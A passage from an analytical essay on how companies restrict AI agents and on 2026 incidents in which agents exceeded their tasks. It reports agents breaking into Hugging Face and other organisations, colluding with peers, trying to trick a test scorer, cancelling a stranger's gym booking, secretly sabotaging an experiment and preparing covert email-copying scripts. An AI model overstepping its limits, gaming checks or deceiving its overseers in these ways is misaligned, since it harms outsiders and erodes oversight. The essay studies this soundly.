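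Pan and colleagues also found that research prototypes take more steps than deployed systems, and they infer that companies reduce an agent's autonomy before release. That inference is plausible, but the comparison is between different systems. Following individual prototypes until release would show whether their developers restricted them.

Using off-the-shelf models fits the economics of foundation models. Teams also told Pan and colleagues that further training is fragile, because they have to repeat it whenever they switch to a new model.

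### An insurance approval

One of the 20 cases is a clinic's counterpart to the insurer's claim software. Before some treatments, a clinic needs the patient's insurer to agree to pay, and preparing the request takes clinicians' time. The team built agents that follow a fixed sequence of steps to prepare the request and obtain approval.

1. The agent looks up what the patient's insurance covers.
2. It reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary.
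3. It identifies risks.
4. A second model scores how confident it is in each response. Low-scoring cases go to a human expert, who also checks a random sample of the high-scoring ones.

The agent decides how to complete each of the first three tasks, but it can't reorder them or change its objective. In Anthropic's terms, this is a workflow with an agent at individual steps. It is also very close to Drexler's idea of a service, in that it uses general knowledge of medicine and insurance for one bounded purpose.

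The team has trouble measuring how well the system works. Public test data don't exist for this kind of work, so the team spent months collecting and labelling its own. After release, mistakes show up late, as financial losses or delays in approving a patient's treatment. By contrast, a programmer may learn of an agent's mistake within minutes from a failed test.

Companies have little reason to remove people from such a process for the sake of speed. In the survey, 66% of systems could take minutes or longer to respond, and 15 of the 20 interviewed teams ran agents that could work in the background, some in hourly or overnight batches. Teams reported that an agent needing several minutes was still about ten times faster than a person. Gwern's argument that human checks become an ever greater disadvantage is weaker where nobody is waiting for the answer than it is for the few systems that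 must respond immediately, such as voice agents.

### Who answered, and when

Pan and colleagues started with teams in their professional network and expanded from there. They distributed the survey at events about agents, through an online course and on social media. The interviewed teams were mostly in the Americas, and each needed its employer's permission to take part. Pan and colleagues therefore advise against treating their percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. Even if the 60 answers about steps had come from a random sample, the 68% would have a margin of error of about 12 points.

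The bias could go in either direction. A company that added a model to its invoice software and never called it an agent probably wouldn't have answered, so fixed workflows may be more common than the study reports. But an employee who spends all day directing a coding agent from Anthropic or OpenAI isn't building an agent, so the study also misses some of the use that gives AI the most latitude.

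The data are also old for this field. Teams named models such as Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3. Some newer models can complete much longer tasks, and companies might restrict them less. The study is good evidence of how companies built agents in 2025, but it can't show whether they kept the same restrictions with the better models of 2026.

### What brought value at 58 companies

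For Anthropic's *Working with AI* (November 2026), three of the company's economists conducted 66 interviews at 58 American companies that use Claude, including law firms, hedge funds, dental groups and a trucking firm. According to Under30CEO's *AI Adoption Is Driving Output, Not Layoffs, Anthropic Study Finds*, the economists listed close to 300 uses of AI and scored each on how much value the business reported and how much it had to change to get that value.

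The most valuable uses almost always required changes to processes, roles or reporting lines. At companies that handed out AI licences and waited, adoption stayed uneven, and teams settled for narrow, single-task uses that brought modest value. La Nación's *2027* cites making slides and doing a one-off analysis as examples of low-value uses.

A narrow task can still be worth automating. La Nación describes a law firm where a developer spent a morning watching the mail room scan, rename and file letters, which took five minutes each. Within a month, the developer had built an AI system to do it. If building it took 160 working hours, the firm would have recovered that time after 1,920 letters, assuming nobody has to check the filing. A person, not the model, identified the task and worked out what the system should do.

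Among AI uses with a clear benefit, 55% increased the company's output, 19% cut costs, and 7% directly benefited employees, according to Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026). Roughly half the output gains came from doing existing work faster. The rest came from better products or new services, such as an agent that answers a dental office's calls late at night.

Whether the poor return on isolated tasks counts against the task-automation description depends on who took on the broader work. The companies that gained most gave people wider roles, so that one person or a small team could handle a whole process, and moved other staff to work that models still do poorly. Qubit's *Nem rúgnak ki, csak nem vesznek fel* (2026) reports that developers at some companies began helping to plan products or talk to customers. In these examples, the employee's job became more general, while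 AI did more of the tasks within it.

The cuts to contract work fit the description more directly. Nine companies had cut outside work such as customer support, software development and legal services. One financial company ended its arrangements with well over a hundred data processors and developers abroad. Qubit attributes the cuts to how easy such tasks are to specify and hand over. These tasks are services in almost exactly Drexler's sense, and the companies had already defined the limits of each task when they first outsourced it.

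Reorganisation is linked to value, but it may not be the cause. Companies are more likely to rebuild a process for an AI use they already expect to be valuable. A manager who has just reorganised a department also has a reason to tell an interviewer that it was worthwhile.

Every company in the sample was an Anthropic customer, so businesses that tried Claude and gave it up are missing. Qubit notes that the sample was neither random nor representative. The interviews do include failures at companies that kept using AI. Huxiu describes a financial forecast that rested on outdated assumptions, and an operations director at a large law firm who dropped a plan to build a recruiting dashboard with AI after working out the cost. But the sample can't show how often a whole deployment fails. VentureBeat reported that Kate Jensen, Anthropic's head of the Americas, called the excitement about company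 agents in 2025 "mostly premature" and said many pilots never reached production. Although this was an awkward admission for a company that sells agents, she was also promoting Anthropic's newer approach.

### What adoption surveys show

Asking companies whether they use agents reveals little about how much latitude those agents have, because a company with a fixed invoice pipeline could answer yes, and so could one whose agents run unsupervised overnight. Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report* is slightly more informative. In its survey, 57% of organisations used agents for multi-stage workflows, and 16% used them for processes that crossed teams or ran from end to end. But a workflow can have several stages and still give the model little latitude, as in the insurance approval, where people fixed every stage. Even a process that crosses five departments may leave the model only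 to decide whether two numbers match.

### How errors accumulate

Teams told Pan and colleagues that they restrict agents mainly to keep them reliable. Short runs help because each added step is another chance to fail. As with the checkpoints in OSWorld 2.0, if mistakes are independent and a single one spoils the job, an agent that gets each step right with probability *r* completes an *n*-step job with probability *r*^*n*. At 99% per step, it completes about 90% of ten-step jobs but only 37% of hundred-step jobs.

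| Reliability per step | Success over 10 steps | Success over 100 steps | Longest run with a 90% chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | 2 steps |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 10 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 105 steps |

The last column is ln 0.9 / ln *r*, rounded down. Cutting the error rate to a tenth allows runs about ten times as long. If errors were the only reason companies stopped agents after ten steps, they should be able to let agents with a tenth of the errors run for about a hundred.

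Real agents correct some of their mistakes, and some mistakes do no harm, so the table understates their success on long runs. But the general pattern appears in actual use. In Anthropic's data from November 2025, Claude did better on long tasks when users divided them into smaller steps and corrected the output, according to iAfrica's *Anthropic Economic Index Finds AI Use Concentrated in Coding*.

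This arithmetic leaves out the reviewer's time. Suppose a job takes 100 steps and a person reviews it after every *m* steps. Each review takes five minutes to get started and one minute for each step. The reviewer catches every mistake, and the agent then redoes that stretch, which the reviewer reads again. There are 100/*m* stretches, and each needs 1/*r*^*m* attempts on average, so the expected reviewing time in minutes is

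*T* = (100/*m*) × (*m* + 5) / *r*^*m*

| Steps between reviews | Reviewing time at 99% per step | Reviewing time at 99.9% per step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 166 minutes | 152 minutes |
| 20 | 153 minutes | 128 minutes |
| 100 | 287 minutes | 116 minutes |

The best interval between reviews is about 20 steps for the less reliable agent and about 68 for the more reliable one, which then takes 115 minutes to review. So a model that makes a tenth of the errors can run more than three times as long between reviews but saves only a quarter of the reviewer's time, because reading 100 steps takes 100 minutes even if none of them contains a mistake.

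The minutes in this example are invented, and a reviewer might need only to skim the steps or run a test, but they show why better models might lengthen runs without saving much human work. To save much more, the company has to stop reviewing everything and decide who is responsible for mistakes that nobody saw.

### Unreliability or accountability

There are two explanations for the restrictions. One is that the models make too many mistakes, which better models would fix. The other, which better models might not fix, is that someone has to be accountable for the result, and checking it takes time and money even when it is right.

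The builders' ranking of their difficulties suggests that unreliability is the main one. Asked for their greatest challenge, 38% chose "core technical performance", 17% chose compliance and user trust, and 3% chose transparency and governance. But only 29 people answered, so these shares represent 11, five and one of them. The technical category also included speed, computing resources and the ability to serve more users. The survey mostly reached engineers, who work on technical problems every day, and a company's lawyers might have ranked the challenges differently.

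Many of the restrictions fit both explanations. Six of the interviewed teams let their agents read information but not change anything. One of these agents diagnoses faults in running software and writes a report, and an engineer decides what to do. The company may leave this decision to an engineer because the agent is often wrong, or because even one wrong change could take the whole service down.

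The exception was a team that let its coding agent explore freely. The team could check the work automatically and keep it away from live systems until it passed. This suggests that companies relax their limits when they can catch mistakes easily. It also supports the view that companies keep runs short because agents are unreliable, although in this case the quality of the checks made the difference, not a better model.

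A more reliable model also doesn't help a cautious company until the company knows it is more reliable. Suppose the clinic's system handles 1,000 requests a week, 900 of them get a high confidence score, and experts check 5% of those, or 45 a week. To be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 high-scoring requests contains a mistake, the team needs about 3,000 checks without finding one, which would take 67 weeks. By then the vendor will probably have replaced the model, and the team will have to start the checks again.

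A new model can make a system less reliable. Pan and colleagues found that teams adapt their instructions and tests to one model's behavior, so switching to a newer one can break a workflow that used to work. Some teams therefore keep the old model running alongside its replacement, and for them a new model creates extra work before it allows any more autonomy.

The price of running the models explains little, since most of the interviewed teams considered it negligible beside the wages of the experts whose work the agents support. The cost of the people around the system matters much more. Anthropic's estimate of how much AI could add to annual growth in labour productivity falls from 1.8 percentage points to between 1 and 1.2 once it allows for reliability, and iAfrica reports that checking, handling errors and redoing work account for the difference. Some of this work is due to unreliability,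 since accurate output needs less redoing, but somebody still has to check which output is accurate.

Reviewers can also refuse to let their work be automated. One company in the *Working with AI* interviews tried to double its expert reviewers' output by automating part of the approval process. The reviewers resisted, and managers considered offering them gift cards to comply. Qubit reports that experts elsewhere were unwilling to help build their own replacements. The software company that He and colleagues studied had far less trouble replacing some human reviews with automated ones. Code is easier to test and reverse than most expert judgements, and programmers may have felt less threatened because AI was raising their output. Companies can therefore automate some human review, but a capable model alone isn't enough.

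Human attention is in short supply even at Anthropic, which understands its models well and wants its staff to use them. This is further evidence of the effort that review takes. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) also reports that hiring managers there increasingly look for autonomy and judgement rather than technical knowledge.

Some apparent distrust may just be poor organisation. One Useful Thing's *The Organizational AI Gap* argues that AI products serve one person at a time, while a company has to coordinate thousands. When the newsletter's own team added Claude to its group chat, Claude took orders from everyone and produced a lot of material, but nobody knew what its role was. Companies can work out such roles with practice, but using a model with higher test scores won't settle them. The argument draws on one team's experience and conversations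 with executives, so it is more useful for ideas than for measurements.

Unreliability probably explains the short runs of 2025 better than the need for accountability and review does. The builders gave it as their reason, the models of that year made frequent mistakes on longer tasks, and the agent with the most freedom did work that was easy to check. Accountability and review better explain why a person still sees the result at the end. If that is right, better models will mostly lead to longer runs between checks, and companies will be slower to remove the person at the end. The "deployment overhang" Anthropic describes would then include checks that companies have good reasons to keep.

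### Data that would separate the explanations

The most useful data would track the same workflow before and after a change of model, recording the agent's error rate, the number of steps it may take alone, and the share of results that a person checks. If the error rate fell from 1% to 0.1% and the company raised the step limit from ten towards a hundred, unreliability was the main reason for the limit. If the limit was still ten a year after the company had confirmed the lower error rate, there was another reason for it. Surveys that record only which model a company uses can't distinguish these cases, because a newer model may be no better at that company's task.

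Comparing tasks with the same error rate but different consequences would also help. An agent might draft the same kind of letter for employees and for customers, and make equally many mistakes in both. If people check only the letters to customers, they are responding to the consequences of mistakes rather than their frequency. Pan and colleagues' interviews already suggest that consequences matter, since teams said they released agents to their own employees first because mistakes there did less damage.

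A company could learn why it needs human reviewers by recording what they change. If they correct one result in five, they are compensating for unreliable output. Reviewers who correct only one in 5,000 may be there because the company wants a named person to take responsibility, but they may also have stopped reading carefully. The company could check for this by adding deliberate mistakes and counting how many the reviewers catch.

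A change in who is liable for an agent's mistakes would be the clearest test of whether companies keep human reviewers for accountability. If an insurer or the model's seller agreed to pay for those mistakes, and companies removed their reviewers within weeks without changing the model, then concern about its reliability couldn't have been the only reason for keeping them.

Researchers also need records from companies that abandoned their agents. Pan and colleagues looked for successful systems, and Anthropic interviewed current customers, so neither study shows whether failed projects gave their agents more or less freedom than successful ones. If most of the failures were agents with few limits, that would partly explain why the surviving projects use fixed workflows, and companies would have sound evidence for their caution.

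## Whether agents keep within the task they are given

An agent that chooses its own steps has fewer built-in limits than the insurance-approval agent, so keeping it to its task depends more on its instructions and access. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and a British government institute disclosed that agents had gone far beyond their tasks, in some cases breaking into other organisations' computers. These incidents are the best evidence so far on whether deployed systems pursue goals that nobody assigned, but most of them fall short of showing that they do.

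### Persistence, unauthorised means and lasting goals

Behaviour is goal-directed if it adapts to circumstances in ways that keep leading towards the same outcome. For example, when one repair fails, the overnight coding agent tries another.

Persistence in an assigned task means continuing to look for a solution after setbacks, and it is much of what customers pay for. It differs from using unauthorised means. If the coding agent can't open a database it needs, finds a colleague's password in an old file, and logs in with it, it is still working on its task, but in a way nobody permitted. An agent that collected passwords every night, whatever its task, would have a goal that outlasts its tasks.

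Changing the task would help to tell these explanations apart. If the programmer gives the agent proper access to the database, an agent that used the password only to get in would no longer need it, while one with a lasting interest in passwords would still take it. Without this comparison, investigators have to rely on logs and on the reasoning that models write out as they work. That reasoning is useful evidence of motive, but it may not fully record what caused the behaviour.

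### Measuring goal-directedness

A model that fails at a task may lack the ability, or may have it and not use it. Everitt and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as how far a model uses the capabilities it has towards the goal it is given. They measured those capabilities on small subtasks, worked out how well a model that used them fully would do on the whole task, and compared this with what the model did. In simplified form, the measure is

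*G* = (*A* − *R*) / (*C* − *R*)

where *A* is the model's actual score, *R* is the score from acting at random, and *C* is the score its capabilities would allow. If random action scores 20, and a model capable of 80 scores 50, then *G* is 0.5. A weaker model that is capable of only 50 and scores 50 has a *G* of 1, though both did equally well.

Most of the Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic models tested were not fully goal-directed. Encouraging them in the prompt made only a moderate difference. But the models dated from early 2025, before the long-running agents of 2026.

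*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that an agent coped with changes to its surroundings that left the task equally hard. In the same behavioural tests, harder tasks and irrelevant cues that resembled goals did affect it. The study also used probes, small programs trained to detect information in a model's internal activity, to check whether the model represented its goal. If probes become reliable, they might help distinguish an agent with its own aim from one that is confused.

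These measurements don't show whether an agent respects limits. An agent that uses the colleague's password raises its *G*, unless the task's scoring penalises doing so. Making agents more goal-directed could therefore lead them to use unauthorised means more often, even if none of them acquires a lasting goal.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents through a cybersecurity test. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later examined the test. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents communicated with one another, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained some of its private data.

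The agents seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it, and to have cared less about stealing the answers. Many of them had been given tasks that were impossible because of faults in the test. They also expected the scorer to check how they had reached their answers, and they spent much of their effort trying to defeat that check, which OpenAI's version didn't include.

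In this case, agents clearly used unauthorised means. They recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical. Over 90% of the 533 agents already communicating when it started quickly joined in anyway, although at least one judged it malicious and stayed out.

Some agents ran experiments that could have made them fail their own tasks because the results would help other agents, which is one sign of a goal beyond the task. But agents recruiting volunteers looked for those with little of their budget left, and some volunteers thought they had already spoiled their own chances, so they had little to lose. The experiments were also still meant to help agents pass the test.

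The investigators found that the agents were generally inclined to help their "peers", though nobody had assigned them to do this. If the same inclination appeared in unrelated jobs, that would be much stronger evidence of a lasting goal. The investigation didn't cover whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern, or how it arose in training.

In a shorter summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. The main model involved was an internal one that OpenAI describes as "highly-persistent", and the released GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI. The company set the period they could study and could remove non-public information from their report. They also had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

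### Three breached organisations and 19 unsanctioned actions

After OpenAI's first disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in six of these runs, a Claude model gained unauthorised access to the real systems of one of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had left them connected.

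The models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that they were real in all four of its runs but never stopped because of it. Mythos 5 considered the possibility but convinced itself that it was still in a simulation. A newer internal model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic found this pattern somewhat encouraging, but the last two models had only one run each, so it could easily be chance.

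In July Anthropic saw no evidence of a model pursuing "a goal of its own", and considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (getting a model to act as its developers intend). In a later assessment, Anthropic found that Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and that it was sometimes willing to take harmful actions "in the narrow pursuit of a task". These findings still concern how Claude carried out its task rather than what goal it pursued, but they place more of the fault with the model.

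The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had a similar incident in late July. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), it ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, including attempts to deceive people. The most serious attempts failed, and AISI found no real-world harm.

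Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%) included an unsanctioned action, as did one of Sol's 35 and none of the 44 runs with other models. Some agents used what earlier ones had left behind, so the runs weren't fully independent, and 21% is a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would take such actions elsewhere.

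AISI concludes that the agents acted to complete their task. In a number of runs, faulty instructions made the task look unsolvable within its intended limits. Those faults can't fully explain the behavior, because agents also overstepped in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, and not told the agents to leave outsiders alone.

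### Cases outside cybersecurity tests

Agents have also overstepped in ordinary use. ITWeb's *AI risk moves from what agents can see* describes a software developer in Melbourne who was fourth on the waiting list for a gym class and asked his agent whether it could move him up. The agent replied that it had already done so by cancelling the booking of the person in first place, and it couldn't undo the cancellation.

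ITWeb also reports a larger count by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which searched more than 183,000 publicly shared transcripts. It found 698 incidents in which commercially available systems acted against their users' intentions or concealed what they had done. Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold over five months, while online discussion of the subject rose 1.7-fold. This suggests that greater attention doesn't fully explain the rise, although the use of agents may have grown faster than discussion of them, which could also account for it. People are also more likely to share a transcript when something has gone wrong, so the count is a poor measure of how common such incidents are.

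Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules*, reports that on 9 October Anthropic disclosed that its agents had also given the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder, submitted a federal form after being told not to, and obtained data from a state website without paying. Submitting the form is the clearest example of crossing a stated limit. The short account doesn't establish whether the false tip was a mistake or a deliberate step towards some end.

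In a case that OpenAI published on 18 November, the agent looks more like it was pursuing a goal beyond its task. Cornelißen (2026), in *Agent baut nach Compaction heimliche Mail-Kopie*, describes how, during a training run, an internal research model was supposed to write a document about health and fitness priorities. Partway through, the harness replaced the long work history with a summary, as harnesses often do. The summary was accurate, but the agent began looking for a script about vehicle costs that nobody had mentioned. It then prepared scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an outside address, but never ran them. OpenAI's automatic monitoring found the case.

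Copying email didn't help with the fitness document, so the agent wasn't overreaching to complete its task. But this happened once, and the agent seems to have lost track of its job rather than pursued an aim it already had. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* quotes OpenAI as saying it suspects, but isn't sure, that the behaviour came from training models to resist prompt injections, which are instructions planted in the text an agent reads. If so, the agent may have reproduced something resembling its training examples.

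Anthropic has also staged situations in which a model might object to its work. In one, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly altered an experiment so that the experiment wouldn't do what the researchers intended, and admitted it only when asked directly. Several other models intervened without permission but disclosed it. Neither persistence nor overreach can explain Gemini's behavior, because it worked against its assigned task. But one staged case can't show whether the same objection would lead to sabotage in unrelated tasks.

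| Case | Persistence in the task | Unauthorised means | Goal beyond the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack | Yes | Yes | Possibly: some agents risked their own tasks to help others |
| Anthropic's three breached organisations | Yes | Yes, though often under a false belief that the targets were simulated | No evidence |
| AISI's 10 runs | Yes | Yes | No evidence |
| Gym booking | Little | Yes | No evidence |
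| Email scripts | No: it abandoned the task | Not for the task | Briefly, probably through confusion |
| Staged sabotage | No | Yes, against the task | Possibly: it acted on an objection |

Outsiders can't classify most other incidents this way. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports on a list of 59 public incidents that the security company Manifold compiled. Only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the root cause, and 12% gave the exact model and version.

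### Loss of control or overreach

Some researchers conclude that giving an agent a bounded task no longer confines its behaviour to that task. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told a conference in November that "significant loss of control events" were already happening and could easily occur in financial markets too. One investigator of the Hugging Face attack called it "a major warning shot" in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence. These researchers argue that the agents had narrow assignments with clear ends, yet harmed or tried to harm outsiders, and that some of the world's most expert developers didn't notice for days.

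Whether these were losses of control depends on the definition. According to Hindustan Times, a United Nations scientific panel uses the term for cases where people can't reliably direct, constrain or stop the system. That fits AISI's case poorly, because AISI stopped all its runs within an hour of its first alert, although the behaviour had begun three days earlier. It fits OpenAI's case better, because OpenAI noticed suspicious internal activity on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had cut the agents off.

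The companies mostly describe overreach, in which developers gave systems very hard tasks, often with safeguards off, and the systems did too much to complete them. OpenAI called the attack "a byproduct of the models attempting to solve the cybersecurity evaluations", and its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) includes "difficult tasks without a safe exit" in its analysis. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier calls such conduct "genie behavior", after a genie that grants a wish in a way the person never wanted. In ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*, the technologist Paul Cragg says that an agent optimises for completing its task and doesn't reliably understand limits that an employee would take for granted.

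The overreach account fits the three July incidents better, because nearly everything the agents did served the tests they were taking. But this supports Drexler less than it might seem to, because he expected that gathering resources would only hinder a service with a bounded task. More access helps when the task is hard enough, and these agents obtained it. However, Drexler's services had bounded resources and time as well as a bounded result, while some of these agents ran for days with a route to the open internet.

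An experiment could test both accounts. Researchers could give the same agents solvable and impossible versions of a task in a sealed environment. They could also vary whether the agents are explicitly banned from outside targets and whether they can report being stuck. If agents overstepped in 20% of impossible runs but almost never when the task was solvable or they could report being stuck, pressure from the task would explain most of the behaviour. If the rate stayed near 20% in every version, something else would have to be causing it.

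Better evidence may come from outside evaluators. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has given access to Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will examine whether models could "covertly work against their developers' intentions", which bears directly on whether agents pursue goals beyond their task. California's attorney general has also sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. The allegation is unproven, but the lawsuit could force OpenAI to release details that voluntary disclosures leave out.

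### What each description implies for risk

If frontier AI is mostly task automation, the main risks are misuse, error and cumulative dependence. A criminal may use a service for fraud, or an insurer's model may misread a claim. Dependence builds up when each decision to delegate is sensible, but together the decisions leave people unable to check the work or take it back. General agents carry all three risks, and they may also act without authorisation in pursuit of a goal, whether or not it is the one they were assigned.

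| Risk | How the harm begins | Whether checking the finished result catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A person asks for something harmful | Rarely, since that person wants the result |
| Error | The system does the task badly | Often |
| Cumulative dependence | People hand over so much that they lose the ability to do or check it | No, since each result may be good |
| Unauthorised pursuit | An agent does something nobody permitted | Often not, since the result may be exactly what the user asked for |

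The last row matters for company workflows in which a person mainly checks the output. The gym agent delivered the right result, and its user would not have noticed anything wrong if the agent hadn't told him how it got that result. Preventing or catching unauthorised methods requires limiting what the agent can access or monitoring its actions as they happen. AISI is now adding both safeguards to the kind of test that previously had neither.

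Counting failures per agent can also mislead, because copies of similar models with similar tasks tend to fail together. If 1,200 agents each had an independent 1% chance of joining an attack, about 12 would join, and the chance of even 50 joining would be negligible. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Among the agents already in contact, participation rose from about 20% to over 90% once one of them had shown that the attack could work. An insurer or regulator therefore can't treat such agents as thousands of separate risks.

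The harm may also fall on people who never chose to use an agent. Reid and colleagues divide deployments into those where one organisation governs every agent, those where several organisations agree on rules, and open environments with no central authority. They argue that each step puts more of the necessary controls beyond the deploying organisation's reach. OpenAI governed all its agents, but Hugging Face, which had no say in the test, still had to defend itself.

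### AI as normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for focusing on the familiar risks. In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), they describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep under their control, and compare it to electricity and the internet. They expect its effects to unfold over decades, because organisations adopt new methods slowly even when the technology improves quickly. They regard catastrophic misalignment as speculative, and prefer policies that make society more resilient to many kinds of failure.

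They argue that a misaligned agent, one that interpreted its instructions in absurd or destructive ways, would fail in minor jobs first, so no organisation would put it in charge of important ones. They also point to ordinary controls, such as auditing, monitoring and giving a system no more access than it needs.

The incidents partly support them. At AISI, people outside the institute stopped the most serious attempt through ordinary caution, and the remedies AISI chose are largely standard security practice. Supporters could add that tests are the minor settings where such failures ought to appear.

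But the July agents did damage before anyone had put them in charge of anything. The argument holds only if a failure in a minor setting stays minor, which isn't true of an agent that can reach the internet and break into a company. It also depends on somebody noticing the failure, and of the three organisations that Claude breached, the two that Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't detected the intrusions themselves. Ordinary controls may still be enough, but developers have to apply them to internal training and testing as well as to products.

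### Bengio's case for AI that doesn't act

In "Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks" (2025), Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues propose that developers build powerful AI systems that aren't agents. They argue that training AI to imitate or please people, or to pursue goals in the world, could produce systems that deceive their developers and resist shutdown. Their alternative, "Scientist AI", is meant to understand the world without pursuing goals of its own. It has two parts. One generates theories that could explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions, giving probabilities that reflect how uncertain the theories are.

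Gwern's argument that agents would outcompete tools also applies to Scientist AI, so it might need the help of regulation. A developer could also turn this question-answering system into an agent by adding a harness that repeatedly queries it for the action that would best achieve a goal and then carries out that action.

Bengio partly anticipates this by proposing Scientist AI as a guardrail for agents that others build anyway. The guardrail would estimate the probability that an agent's next action causes harm, and block the action if that probability was too high. The 2026 incidents support this part of his proposal most directly, since nobody at AISI was monitoring the agents' actions as they happened.

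However, a guardrail for long runs would have to be extremely accurate. If it wrongly blocks one harmless action in 1,000, about 39% of 500-step runs will include at least one false alarm (1 − 0.999^500 ≈ 0.39), and users may start approving blocked actions without reading them. At one in 10,000, the share falls to about 5%. Narayanan and Kapoor's simpler remedy of restricting access requires no such estimate, but it rules out some of the open-ended work people want agents to do.

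## Whether many bounded agents add up to a general one

Bengio's guardrail would judge one action at a time, and most company safeguards limit one agent at a time. Neither shows what many agents do together. A laboratory could run thousands of agents, each with a small task and a clear endpoint, while together they pursued a loosely defined goal for months. Drexler expected general capability to come from such combinations, so his forecast partly depends on whether the combination is itself a general agent.

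### Drexler's case for combining services

Drexler pictured a broadly capable system coordinating narrower ones, much as a company coordinates its departments, and thought AI research could be organised the same way. Putting all the work inside one system would recreate the same divisions, but in a form nobody could inspect.

Drexler argued that a collection of bounded agents need not behave like one agent. Rival services can propose different plans for a client to choose from, so they need not all share a single goal. Other services can criticise the plans, and these critics have little opportunity to collude with the systems they check if they have different abilities and roles and no memory of earlier dealings. People can also choose the aims of the fast inner loop and watch for danger without taking part in the loop themselves.

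He was less reassuring about drift. He expected competition, like evolution, to favour combinations of services that gather resources or spread, even when each service has limited goals. Reid and colleagues warn of groups of agents with collective capabilities that no member has and nobody approved. But a group can gain a capability without gaining a goal, so new capabilities alone don't make it an agent.

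### The coordinator as the agent

The main objection to Drexler's picture concerns the model that hands out the work:

1. Somebody gives a model a loose goal, such as making language models reason better.
2. The model divides the goal into tasks and assigns each one to another agent.
3. It reads the results, drops some lines of work and starts others.
4. It is therefore choosing its own steps towards a loose goal over a long period, as a general agent does, and the other agents are its tools.

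A system can still be an agent when each of its workers has a bounded task. Each call to a language model is bounded too, since it takes in some text, produces some text and stops. If a chain of bounded calls could never be an agent, nobody could build an agent on a language model.

Delegation can also leave people writing very few of the instructions. Suppose a person instructs one agent, which instructs ten others, each of which instructs ten more, each of which instructs another ten. The person wrote one of the 1,111 instructions (1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000). The thousand agents at the bottom may all have tasks as narrow as reading an invoice. The person's instruction could still be a detailed plan that settles nearly everything important, so the count alone doesn't show who is in charge.

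Drexler could answer by dividing the coordinator's job as well. One service would propose plans, another would estimate their costs, and a person would choose. No single part would then have both the goal and the power to act on it. This works only if the services judge independently and the person reads the plans before choosing. Copies of one model may approve each other's plans because they have the same blind spots.

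Agents can also combine without a coordinator. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes nine Claude agents that worked in parallel on one research problem and shared their findings through a common forum. The objection doesn't apply to that arrangement unless one agent starts directing the others. But in the attack on Hugging Face, agents organised themselves for something nobody had assigned, so the lack of an official coordinator doesn't settle whether the objection applies.

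### Three tests for the whole

One test is where the goal is stored. Suppose whoever wrote the original instruction goes on leave, and every agent restarts with a fresh memory. If the agents finish their current tasks and then wait, only that person had the goal. If they keep starting new work towards the same end, the goal is stored elsewhere, perhaps in a plan that the agents read and rewrite themselves.

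Another test is who decides which work to start, which to give more computing power and which to drop. A company could use its records to count the projects that agents began without a request and the agent recommendations that people overruled. If people approved all of 500 recommendations, either the recommendations were excellent or people were approving them without really evaluating them.

The last test is whether anyone can stop the whole system. They would have to know which agents are running, halt all of them, and keep the work from resuming elsewhere. Reid and colleagues note that an organisation can do this only while it governs every agent involved. The test measures control more than agency, since a company that can stop everything could still be running an obedient general agent, and a badly managed collection of services might have no off-switch.

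### Claude's share of Anthropic's research

Companies have combined bounded agents most extensively in AI research inside the leading laboratories. In September 2026 Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of its AI research and development Claude does. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that the index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement).

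At AL3, AI "collaborates" by doing large chunks of work under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads" by completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. The share of work at AL4 rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, so at least 64% was at AL3. None of the work Anthropic measured reached AL5.

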